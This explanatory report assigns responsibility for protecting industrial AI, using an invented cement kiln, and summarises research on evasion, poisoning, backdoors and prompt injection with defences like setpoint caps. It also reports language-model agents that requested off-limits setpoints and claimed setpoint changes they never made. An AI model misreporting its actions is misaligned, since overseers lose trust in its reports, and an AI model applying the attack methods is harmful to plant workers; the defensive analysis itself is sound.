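# Who is responsible for protecting industrial AI from adversarial attack

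## What is an adversarial attack on industrial AI, and who could be responsible for it?

Industrial AI is the use of machine learning, language models or AI agents (software that takes actions on its own) to monitor, advise on or control industrial production. Factories use it to spot defective products on a conveyor, to predict when a pump will fail and, in some plants, to adjust the machines. An adversarial attack makes such a system behave wrongly by deliberately manipulating its inputs, its training data, its instructions or the model itself. A model usually reaches the machinery through several companies' products and services, so more than one company could have prevented a given attack or limited the damage, and it is often unclear which should have.

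*The Duo of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data for Industry 4.0* (Jagatheesaperumal, Rahouti and colleagues, 2021), a review of the uses of AI in modern factories, concludes that "all the stakeholders should show the responsibility of risk prevention and mitigation". This is reasonable but hard to act on, because the paper does not list the stakeholders, say what each should do, or say who answers for the failure if one of them does nothing.

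The factory review supports the sentence only by citing *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020), with which it shares two authors. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* says in nearly the same words that technical defences "are not magic", so all authorities and organisations share the responsibility. But it also lists the accountability of service providers and operators among the problems it leaves to future work. The factory review therefore repeats a general appeal for cooperation without addressing accountability, which would have made the appeal usable.

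Jagatheesaperumal and colleagues also write in their review that many companies rent machine learning as a service and leave security to the provider, assuming that popular software toolkits already withstand manipulation. If every company in a chain reasons this way, none of them does the security work they are all responsible for.

### Where AI sits in a plant

"Industry 4.0" is the common name for connecting factory machines to computer networks and AI. The name comes from a 2011 German government project and implies a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and computer control. *STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021), a design for secure manufacturing software, lists its components as cyber-physical systems (machines with computing built in), cloud computing, networked industrial sensors and AI. The most important change for security is that equipment that once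 ran on closed networks now exchanges data with offices and outside suppliers.

The equipment is operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, uses this term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A wrong output in OT can therefore cause a physical action, such as opening a valve, rather than just a bad document as in an office system.

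Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's systems into levels. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies used the model to show where AI already appears or might appear. The table gives one of their examples for each level.

| Level | What is there | One use of AI |
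|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from the devices serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one machine or process | A lightweight model inside the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the software behind them | A model looks for early signs of an equipment fault and alerts staff |
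| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management software and historians, which archive plant data | A model predicts when machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate computing | Language models and agents help to organise workflows |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into forecasts or classifications, are typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the plant has exported. Most of the uses in the table inform a person, who can ignore a bad recommendation. CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In the same guidance, however, CISA expects automation vendors to sell more devices whose AI can modify control.

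Cloud-hosted AI fits the Purdue model badly. It runs outside the plant altogether and can still send values down to level 1.

### A cement kiln as the running case

This example uses an invented cement plant. Its kiln is a long, slowly rotating furnace that heats limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C to make clinker, the raw material of cement. The kiln burns a lot of fuel, and the plant's owner wants to burn less.

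A model developer has trained a machine-learning model for this purpose, and the model runs on a cloud host's servers. Every few minutes it receives temperatures and exhaust-gas measurements from the plant and returns setpoints, the target values for a controller to maintain, for the fuel feed and the exhaust fan. An automation vendor makes the controller. An integrator connected the cloud service to the controller and configured what the model may change. The plant operator runs the kiln and supplies the historical records the developer uses to train and occasionally retrain the model. Control-room staff can see and override the setpoints, but they do not approve each one.

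Bad setpoints have physical consequences. A kiln makes poor clinker if it runs too cool, and running too hot can ruin its brick lining, which stops production while a crew replaces it. Too little air leaves carbon monoxide in the exhaust, and in some dust filters that gas can explode.

### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that machine learning gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not, because it is statistical and based on data. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional controller, so an attacker must find an error in the code or steal access to it. A trained model derives its rules from examples. An attacker can therefore alter those examples, or the inputs the model later receives, even when the code runs as intended.

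An evasion attack alters the input to a running model so that its output is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues describe the basic form, in which a model M assigns an input X to class 1 and the attacker looks for a function F such that M assigns X′ = F(X) to class 2, while a person notices no difference between X and X′. The attacker may want one particular wrong output, which makes the attack targeted, or may accept any wrong output. On an inspection line, the attacker might change a few pixels in the camera feed so that the model passes a cracked casting as sound.

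An attacker does not need to know how the model works inside. They can query it repeatedly and adjust the input by trial and error, or practise on a substitute model, since inputs that mislead one model often mislead others. The same idea applies to the kiln, although its inputs are columns of numbers instead of pictures. A small downward shift in a temperature reading, well within the usual noise, could lead the model to call for more fuel than the kiln needs.

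Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Suppose a factory trains a maintenance model on vibration records, and somebody relabels the records of failing bearings as healthy. The model then learns to ignore the signs of failure it should detect. Ahmad and colleagues cite an experiment on about 17,000 health records in which poisoning 30 per cent of the training data cut a classifier's accuracy by about 28 per cent. This crude attack is weak evidence about factories, because someone who controls that large a share of a plant's records probably has easier ways to do harm. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted poisoning, which aims at particular cases and so may barely change overall accuracy.

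A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data or by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Jagatheesaperumal and colleagues call the second method a trojan attack and note that it changes neither the model's structure nor its behaviour on normal samples. For example, a parts-sorting model from an outside supplier might sort correctly for years, except that it accepts any part with a small blue dot in one corner. An acceptance test would miss this unless it happened to include a part with the dot.

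Prompt injection places hostile instructions in text or data that a language model reads. A direct injection comes from the person typing to the model, while an indirect one is in other material that the model reads during its task. For example, a factory might use a language model to summarise contractors' reports and update the maintenance schedule. An attacker could hide an instruction in a report, in white text on a white page where no employee would see it, telling the model to mark an overdue valve inspection as complete. The kiln's model takes in numbers, so this attack reaches the kiln only if somebody adds a language model to the control process, such as an assistant that reads shift notes and proposes setpoints.

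Model theft is often listed alongside these attacks, but it falls outside the definition here because copying a model does not make the original misbehave. A thief can, however, use the stolen copy to practice an evasion attack in private.

### Intrusion and drift

An intruder who shifts a temperature reading so that the kiln's AI model calls for more fuel has carried out an adversarial attack. Stealing a password and typing a higher fuel setpoint into the kiln's controller is an ordinary intrusion, because the AI plays no part in it. Adversarial attacks often involve an ordinary intrusion too, since an attacker usually has to break in before shifting a reading or editing an archive. CISA therefore treats access control, auditing and encryption as still necessary for AI systems, and treats AI-specific risks as additional.

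Model drift is a loss of accuracy over time as a model meets data that its training did not represent. It involves no attacker, and changes to the production process can cause it. If the cement plant switches from coal to shredded tyres, a model trained on coal-fired operation will start to give poor setpoints.

Definitions of an attack vary. Ahmad and colleagues count a defective traffic light or bad weather as an "unintentional" attack on a vehicle's AI, whereas Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their field flaws that arise outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. The narrower definition is more useful for assigning responsibility, because drift requires regular maintenance, while an attack requires defending against someone who adapts. Still, control room staff may not know at first whether they are dealing with drift or an attack. If clinker quality declines over several weeks,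 the cause could be a new fuel or a poisoned data archive, and whoever investigates has to be able to consider both.

### The parties

CISA tells plant operators to define roles and responsibilities with the maker of the AI system, the OT supplier and any integrator or managed service provider. It compares this arrangement to the shared ownership of cloud systems. The kiln case involves these companies and the cloud host.

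Other parties are less directly involved with the machinery. Data suppliers provide records or labels for training. At the kiln, the plant operator fills this role, but a developer may also buy data or combine records from several plants. Insurers can ask for precautions before they cover a loss, and can charge more where precautions are missing. Regulators and standards bodies write the rules, and regulators can enforce them. Insurers and regulators cannot repair a model themselves, so they act by influencing the companies that can.

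One company may fill several of these roles. For example, a vendor may train its own model and also rent out the cloud service. Manufacturers also build AI themselves. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* that, typically, either production engineers learn AI as they go or an AI team with little background in manufacturing does the work. In both cases the plant operator is also the model developer, so it has no outside developer to share the duties with.

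Experts who consider AI in general place most of the responsibility with developers and public authorities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds. For most of the risks, the median expert rated the responsibility of both general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies at 4 or 5, where 5 means "primarily responsible". Providers of computing, cloud services and data scored comparatively low, and users were rated "moderate" at most. These results apply only loosely to the kiln, because the experts were rating makers of large general-purpose models. A firm that trains a model for kilns is a specialist, and it may depend on the plant operator for nearly everything it knows about the process.

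### Four meanings of responsibility

Part of the trouble with "all the stakeholders" is that "responsibility" has several meanings. Brintrup and colleagues found that the literature on trustworthy AI uses the word loosely. Some writers treat accountability and responsibility as a single requirement, others mean only that someone should be legally responsible after a failure, and ethical guidelines rarely define either word. Saeri and colleagues more carefully split responsibility into obligation (who should address a risk), capability (who can) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). These are grounds for holding a party responsible. What the party is responsible *for* is a separate question with at least four answers.

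In one possible attack on the kiln, someone breaks into the plant's data archive and lowers a year of temperature records by a few degrees. The developer retrains the model on the altered records, and the new version runs the kiln too hot until the lining fails.

The duty to prevent concerns what the parties should have done before the attack. The operator could have guarded the archive better, and the developer could have checked the records before training on them. Which party can block a given attack is a technical question, and more than one party may be able to do so.

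The duty to respond begins when something goes wrong. Someone has to notice the problem, return the kiln to manual or conventional control, and withdraw the bad version of the model. The control-room staff can take over the kiln in minutes, but they cannot retrain a model that belongs to another company or warn that company's other customers.

After an attack, someone has a duty to explain what happened. The operator's insurer, a regulator or an injured worker may want that explanation, and the evidence is split among several parties. The operator holds the archive, the developer holds the training records, and the cloud host may hold the log of which version was running on which day. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulations require one.

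Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm, and it need not fall on the party that failed in any of the other three. Ahmad and colleagues describe a debate over self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where victims may have no driver or shooter to hold accountable. Some writers in that debate propose holding a pool of programmers, manufacturers, operators and public bodies accountable together. With such a pool, the kiln's operator would know whom to approach about the ruined lining, but not how much each member should pay, or whether the operator itself should bear part of the cost because the attacker broke into its archive.

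## Which party can stop which attack?

A duty to prevent attacks is useful only if the company that has it can act against them, and that depends on where the attack enters. In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) listed the points along an input's path where an attacker could interfere with a deployed model: the physical scene, the sensor, the communication channel and the server that runs the model. They also included the model itself, which someone may have tampered with before installation, and the adaptive attack, in which the attacker sends test inputs to learn where the model's decisions change. They matched each entry with a defence and with the professionals who have the skills for it.

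| Attack point | Defence | Professional role |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the physical scene | Preprocessing, which filters an input before the model receives it | System and software developers |
| Sensor or other input/output device | Testing and reliability work | Staff who deploy and run software and AI |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security staff |
| Server's operating system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security staff |
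| Model structure | Formal methods (mathematical checks on the model) | Data and machine-learning scientists |
| Adaptive attack | A model that keeps changing or learning | Data and machine-learning scientists, network staff |

The table divides the work among job roles, as if one organisation employed them all. In the kiln case, the developer, cloud host, automation vendor and plant operator may each have network security staff, and the table doesn't specify whose staff should protect the link between the cloud and the controller.

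Gupta and Dasgupta also exclude poisoning, arguing that it happens during training and so is not an attack on a deployed system. That is reasonable for a model that its developer trains once. But the kiln's model is retrained from time to time on the kiln's own records, so corrupting those records does attack the deployed system, after a delay.

Their table is based on a literature review and contains no measurements. Later experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, give a better idea of what an attacker needs at each point and how much harm an attack there can do.

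### The physical scene

Gupta and Dasgupta thought it was hard to attack a model through the physical scene. Printing and rephotographing a subtle pattern tends to remove its effect, and common filters catch much of what survives. They noted that adversarial patches are different. These printed patterns are easy for people to see and do not have to be subtle to mislead the model.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test of a patch on a real robot arm controlled by a model that turned camera images and a written task into movements. The researchers placed an 18-centimetre-square patch in the workspace, facing the overhead camera, and ran two handling tasks 50 times each with and without it. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on the other. An attacker who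 has the finished patch only needs to put it in the camera's view.

Designing the patch can require more access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares attackers who can see inside a robot's model with attackers who cannot. On a standard set of robot tasks, attackers with access made the robot fail every time, and those without it made the robot fail 86 per cent of the time with simulated patches. The robot failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one, so the attackers did not cause some of the failures. Still, keeping the model secret gave little protection. The researchers also showed a printed patch to a real arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there until they removed the patch.

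Written words in the scene can also be an attack if a language model reads them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers hostile text on notices, labels and signs. The text went straight to the language model rather than through a camera, so the experiment tested whether a robot's language model obeys such text, but not whether a camera in a dusty workshop would pick it up.

Patches have weaknesses. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch against a general object detector, using 540 frames from a phone camera. The detector's average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack, and two filters effectively removed the patch. A third filter tended to mistake people for patches, which would be dangerous near a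 robot.

The plant operator decides who can approach a robot and what can hang in its camera's view. The model developer is responsible for building a filter, and the integrator often chooses the camera's position and the lighting.

### Cameras and sensors

An attacker who controls the camera can fool the model without printing anything. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), part of a project on secure AI for manufacturing, describes an attacker who exploits a weakness in an inspection camera so that the model passes defective products. The earlier *Machine Beats Machine* (2022) used 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands to study whether other models could recognise images that an attacker had altered.

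More recent results suggest that the danger varies a lot between products. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) scores an inspection model on ordinary and attacked images. The score is the chance that the model rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random sound one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Under attack, the score fell from 100 to 99.9 per cent for leather, from 100 to 71.3 per cent for metal nuts, and from 99.8 to 54.0 per cent for hazelnuts, with a wide spread around the last figure. A factory that makes metal nuts would therefore learn very little from a supplier's successful test on leather. The test has to use the factory's own products, which the operator has but the developer may not.

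Predictive maintenance models take readings over time instead of pictures. *ConfGuard* (2026) reuses an attack by Basak and colleagues, who altered sensor readings from turbofan engines so that a model misjudged the engines' remaining life. The altered readings also misled other models. According to *ConfGuard*, two later defences make the prediction harder to corrupt but don't protect the decision that follows, such as an AI agent's choice to postpone a repair.

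Developers can sometimes make a model more robust with little effort. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) found that the fault-diagnosis models that best resisted targeted attacks all normalised their data, or rescaled it to a standard range. Adding this step to a weaker model made it more robust. The result is old and comes from tests against two well-known attacks, so it is little evidence of how well the step works against an attacker who knows about it.

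### The communication link and the host computer

An attacker can also alter readings on their way from the sensor to the model. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes a server that collects data from old and new factory machines. In its attack scenario, someone poses as a maintenance technician to get into the production network, then alters the readings that a cooling system sends to the server over an unsecured link. Intruders on the server's protected side could not tamper with the data. Any AI model fed by that server would have received the false readings, although the experiment did not attack a model. Encryption further along the route would not have prevented this, because the readings had already been altered.

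The operator and integrator can isolate an old machine like this or put a protective device in front of it. They cannot make it support a secure protocol themselves, because that requires a new product or an update from the machine's vendor.

Gupta and Dasgupta point out that an attacker with full control of the link or the server can simply replace the model's output with the desired one. This is easier than fooling the model, so adversarial inputs are useful mainly to someone with partial control, who can slightly change the readings but cannot replace the output. An intruder on the kiln's cloud server could send the controller any fuel setpoint, even if the model resisted every adversarial input. The cloud host is the party best placed to prevent this kind of ordinary intrusion.

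An intruder still benefits from fooling an AI model whose job is to detect intruders. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with a Siemens controller, commercial network equipment and a liquid-mixing process. Their attacker had already compromised field equipment or its connection to the controller, and used a learning algorithm to time small disturbances that would wear out parts and spoil the product. The researchers used five types of neural network to try to detect the attack.

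The attacks worked better when the attacker knew more about the detectors. Recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, fell by 17 to 28 per cent when the attacker had no inside knowledge, 29 to 69 per cent with partial knowledge, and up to 99.95 per cent with full knowledge. Secrecy helped much more here than it did against the robot patches, so a developer or vendor has reason to keep a detector's details secret. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that check physical rules, such as whether a tank's level agrees with the flow into it.

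### The training data and the model

Poisoning can take very little data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed. Each detector learned what normal operation looked like and raised an alarm when something departed from it. They then added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent of its original size.

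They measured performance by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of attacks the detector catches. With 1 per cent of added attack records, a detector that compares each record with its nearest neighbours fell from 0.85 to 0.34. The neural network that had scored best on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Four simpler detectors lost less than 0.07 under every attack tested, though they started lower, at 0.73 to 0.81.

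A developer who looked only at accuracy on clean data would have chosen the neural network. Choosing the type of model is therefore a defence, and the developer usually makes that choice. The plant operator cannot tell how a model handles contaminated data from an accuracy figure in a sales brochure, but it can ask for a test with such data.

Ozbek and colleagues used only one dataset, and they assumed that the data for setting the alarm threshold and for the final test stayed clean. In a real plant, the same intruder might corrupt those data too. They also did not optimise their attacks against particular detectors, so a more capable attacker might do more damage. Adding a small amount of random noise to normal records had little effect.

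A mathematical paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), deals with control itself, which is closer to the kiln. It models a process as

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),

where x(k) is the state of the process at step k, for example its temperatures, and u(k) is the control action. An engineer uses recorded data to design a controller u(k) = Kx(k). The process is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has a size below 1, because disturbances then die out. The attacker alters only the recorded states and knows neither A and B nor the engineer's method of choosing K. The aim is to make any controller that the engineer derives from the false records, within the paper's assumptions, unstable on the real process.

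The attacker therefore needs access to the plant's records but not to the running controller. A kiln is not a simple linear process, and the developer would presumably test a new model in simulation first. That test would help only if the simulation were not based on the same false records.

An attack can also come through the company that trains the model. *BadTime* (2025) considers a customer who uploads data, a model design and training settings to a service that an attacker controls. The customer can inspect the design, so the attacker leaves it unchanged and plants a backdoor through training. The model is meant to forecast accurately until a short pattern appears in a few sensor readings, and then to forecast what the attacker wants. The paper covers forecasting in general rather than factories, but it shows why checking the design and measuring accuracy on ordinary data would not be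 enough for the kiln's operator.

Gupta and Dasgupta considered tampering with the model before installation the most concerning threat on their list. They suggested testing the model extensively and regularly, and comparing its output with that of other AI systems. A factory making this comparison needs a model from a different source, since two models from the same compromised training service could share the same backdoor.

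### Documents that a language model reads

Prompt injection needs less access than most of these attacks, because plants accept documents from outsiders every day. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models turn industrial documents into structured ones, for example by writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. In 3,000 trials, the researchers either hid a hostile instruction in the source document or added one to the end of the prompt.

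The attack succeeded in 65.1 per cent of trials. Instructions in the source document worked 57.0 per cent of the time, and instructions in the prompt, which an outsider would find harder to reach, worked 73.2 per cent of the time. The choice of model mattered more than the task. The most vulnerable model was a small open one, at 89.7 per cent, and the least was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, at 10.7 per cent (the paper gives two version names for it).

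The documents were synthetic, and four of the five models were small or old by late 2026, so the overall rate probably overstates the risk with a good current model. More worryingly, even the Claude model followed 45 per cent of the instructions to replace a true fact with a false one. Watson and colleagues suggest that this kind of instruction looks like an ordinary correction. An instruction to ignore all previous rules is easier to recognise as hostile, and the Claude model followed none of that kind.

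The proposed remedy is to compare the output with several sources of truth. The developer and the operator are both needed, because the developer can choose a more resistant model, but only the operator has the inspection log needed to detect a contractor's false report.

### Incidents in working plants

All these results come from laboratories, testbeds or mathematics, and the documented real-world incidents differ from them. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) mentions a 2025 incident in Norway in which attackers manipulated the setpoints of a dam's control system, but it does not describe any AI in that system.

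Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) summarises a survey on AI threats to OT by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Of the respondents, 44 per cent named devices reachable from the internet as an initial way in for attackers, 30 per cent named supply-chain compromise, and 58 per cent said they had seen malware that adapted to avoid detection. These are ordinary intrusions or attacks by intruders using AI. Neither the survey summary nor the water-treatment paper reports a case of someone fooling a working plant's AI.

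This is not strong evidence that it has never happened, because a plant whose AI performs badly may blame drift and retrain the model without looking for an attacker.

In 2021 Gupta and Dasgupta judged that defending against adversarial attacks did not yet require significant resources beyond standard cybersecurity. The incidents above fit that judgement and are a good reason for plant operators to fix exposed devices before addressing adversarial patches. But laboratory attacks have since become stronger, and some industrial AI can now act directly. According to Help Net Security, 26 per cent of operational AI deployments in the SANS survey can write data or commands back to control systems.

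### Checks on what the AI may change

Most of the defences so far try to stop an attacker from fooling the model. A plant can also check the AI's commands before they reach the machinery, to limit the damage if those defences fail.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints at a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber, but sent every command through fixed software that did not depend on the agent. The software checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was within range and whether a person had recently intervened. It also limited the size of each change and the total change over time.

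In 14 runs, the software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Of those 25, fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits for the run, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. No attacker was involved. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not the limits, and the agents tried other setpoints that they connected with the goal. They still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

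The software's limits applied regardless of why a command was wrong, so they should also restrain a hijacked agent. In the temperature runs, raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree warmed the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the software allowed a cumulative change of 3 °C. A hijacked agent could therefore have warmed the chamber by only about half a degree through that setpoint. But the limit also interfered with the assigned task, which was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. One run ended early after the agent kept asking for changes beyond the cumulative limit.

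Joo and Kim's software also recorded every accepted or refused command. This proved necessary because, in at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it had issued no commands. An investigator who relied on the agent's account after an accident would be misled.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that operates a coating machine through the machine's existing control software. The software applies the same interlocks, which block unsafe actions, to the agent as to a person at the operator panel. Because the interlocks are outside the agent, the agent cannot bypass them, and an intruder who controls only the agent should not be able to either. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts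 to break it. The software also has no model of the coating process, so it could keep the machine safe and still let it produce a faulty coating.

Other designs check the likely effect of a command as well as its size. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), every change the language model proposes must first pass a simulation. It must stay within the operating limits, avoid abrupt changes in torque and not make control worse. *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses mainly fixed rules to approve or reject an AI's plan for handling a fault, and hands control to the plant's safety system if no safe plan emerges in time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) states the general principle that the language model should never have the authority to execute its own decisions. It also considers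 prompt injection a credible threat once the model reads text from the plant.

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking AI-written setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do for values a person enters. He would also reject values outside equipment limits, cap the rate of change, flag values outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

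Fixed limits cannot stop a small error that stays within them. *ConfGuard* addresses this by comparing an AI agent's maintenance decision with a calibrated physical model of the equipment. According to the paper, the plant can choose how many false alarms to accept, and there is an upper limit on the damage, even from an attacker who adapts to the check. A physical check still needs measurements that attackers have not altered. In the water-treatment paper, attackers alter both the commands and the readings, so the process seems to behave as expected. The plant then needs at least one measurement that does not travel over the compromised link.

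### From job roles to companies

The next table shows which company controls each of these defences in an arrangement like the kiln's. "Fooled" here means the model is already producing the output an attacker wants.

| Defence | Who controls it | What they need from another party | Does it help once the model is fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, harden and retrain the model | Model developer | Honest records from the plant operator | Only as a later repair |
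| Test the model before use | Model developer and plant operator | Access to the model from the developer, realistic cases from the operator | No |
| Protect the data archive | Plant operator | Checks by the developer on the data it receives | No |
| Control access to sensors and the scene around them | Plant operator | Suitable placement by the integrator | No |
| Secure the communication link | Integrator and plant operator | Support for secure communication in the vendor's and host's products | No |
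| Secure the server and watch for probing | Cloud host | A description of normal use from the developer | No |
| Cap setpoints and their rate of change | Plant operator | A controller from the vendor that enforces the caps, and wiring or configuration by the integrator that leaves no way round them | Yes |
| Compare the process with an independent measurement | Plant operator | Often a process model from the vendor or developer | Yes, if the attacker has not altered that measurement too |
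| Isolate the AI and return to conventional control | Plant operator | A working fallback from the vendor and integrator | Yes |

The division changes when one company has several roles. An automation vendor that trains the model itself can both retrain it and build the caps into its controller. When a factory builds its own AI, its production engineers may not think to test for a backdoor, and AI specialists new to manufacturing may not notice that a recorded temperature is physically impossible.

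Testing is the clearest case of a defence that the developer and the operator have to share. The developer knows how the model works and can run thousands of altered inputs through it, but may not know that the plant changes fuel every autumn, or that one thermometer reads low after cleaning. The operator knows these things but may have access only to the model's outputs. If each tests alone, each may miss attacks that the other could find.

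Caps also depend on more than one party, although they are easily mistaken for a simple setting that the operator should have switched on. The operator knows that its kiln lining is old and should not get too hot, and the vendor knows what the controller can enforce. The integrator knows whether the cloud service has a second route to the machinery, perhaps one left open after commissioning.

### The kiln

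Suppose an attacker makes one of the kiln's temperature sensors read slightly low. The AI model calls for more fuel, which would be correct if the reading were true. The cloud host sees a normal request from a legitimate customer, and the developer sees a model that is working as designed. The plant operator has the best chance of noticing, because it can compare the reading with another sensor and with laboratory samples of the clinker.

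A cap would give its staff time to do so. If s is the current fuel setpoint, U is the highest value the controller will accept from the AI, and r is the largest permitted rise per hour, the AI needs at least (U − s)/r hours to reach the limit. With room for a 4 per cent rise and a cap of 0.5 per cent per hour, that is eight hours, or about one shift. These numbers are invented, and a real plant would have to study its kiln to choose its own. The cap only postpones the damage if the lining cannot withstand U for long. But U also has to be far enough above the normal setpoint for the AI to respond when the kiln needs more fuel.

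Suppose the attacker lowers a year of temperatures in the plant's archive, as in the earlier example, and the developer retrains the model on them. The operator and the developer can still catch the error before the new version takes over. For a few days, the cloud host can run the old and new versions on the same live readings, while only the old one controls the kiln. If the new version's fuel settings are consistently higher, the developer can show where the two differ, and the operator can judge whether anything about the kiln justifies the extra fuel. This test would probably catch a model that always runs the kiln too hot, but it would not expose a backdoor that only a rare pattern of readings triggers.

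In a third attack, an intruder takes over the cloud server and sends a dangerous fuel setpoint directly. Testing and retraining the model would not stop this, and the intruder would also control any limit set inside the cloud service. The limit has to be in the controller at the plant or in a separate device in front of it. If the vendor's controller cannot enforce a limit, the integrator can add such a device. Otherwise, the operator can let the AI recommend setpoints and have control-room staff enter them by hand, though it would lose some of the fuel savings it bought the AI for.

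## Do companies know who is responsible today?

The kiln's operator will only limit the AI's commands at the controller if it knows that the cloud service can send commands there. Many plants are unsure about this. According to Help Net Security, 37 per cent of industrial organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to OT had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26 per cent could write to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26 per cent could, so the true share might be anywhere from about a quarter to about a half.

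In the survey report, Michael Hoffman describes an arrangement much like the kiln's, with an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor whose equipment the AI can reach. He found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controls. At the kiln, the developer might document a model that calculates fuel setpoints, the host might document a service that passes data between customers' systems, and the vendor might document a controller that accepts setpoints over a network. The operator could read all three accurate descriptions and still not learn that an intruder on the cloud server can turn up the fuel. The integrator knew this when it made the connection, but may never have written it down.

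The percentages are hard to generalise. The SANS Institute's announcement of the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), includes a presentation by the sponsor, the security company OPSWAT. Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security's article gives the number of respondents or explains how SANS recruited them. Someone who answered "unsure" might also have had a colleague in production who knew the answer. Even so, it is worrying if the people who defend a plant do not know what its AI can change.

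A second survey from 2026 suggests that few companies have examined the question systematically. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports the results of the survey, which was run by Takepoint Research and sponsored by Nozomi and another seller of OT security products. Only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped the points where an AI's decisions might directly affect machinery, safety systems or the running of the plant, and reviewed the result. Just over a third had controls against manipulation of their AI, and 7.6 per cent were very confident in those controls because someone had tested them. But the survey was mainly about AI for cybersecurity, and many respondents were still evaluating or planning it, so some may have had nothing to map because they had no AI that could affect a physical process.

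### The 2020 interviews

The best-known evidence that companies leave this work to their suppliers is an older study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

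Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries to already be secure against manipulation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this expectation came from experience with ordinary software, where the analysts assumed a large company had tested its library before releasing it. The assumption does not carry over well to machine learning, because the publisher has usually never seen the training data or the finished model.

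Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service from outside providers. One respondent said they "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Kumar and colleagues write that organisations "seem to" push responsibility onto providers in this way, but they do not count how many did.

In the interviews with 28 organisations, 22 of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organisations or government bodies. One security analyst said their organisation's main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic".

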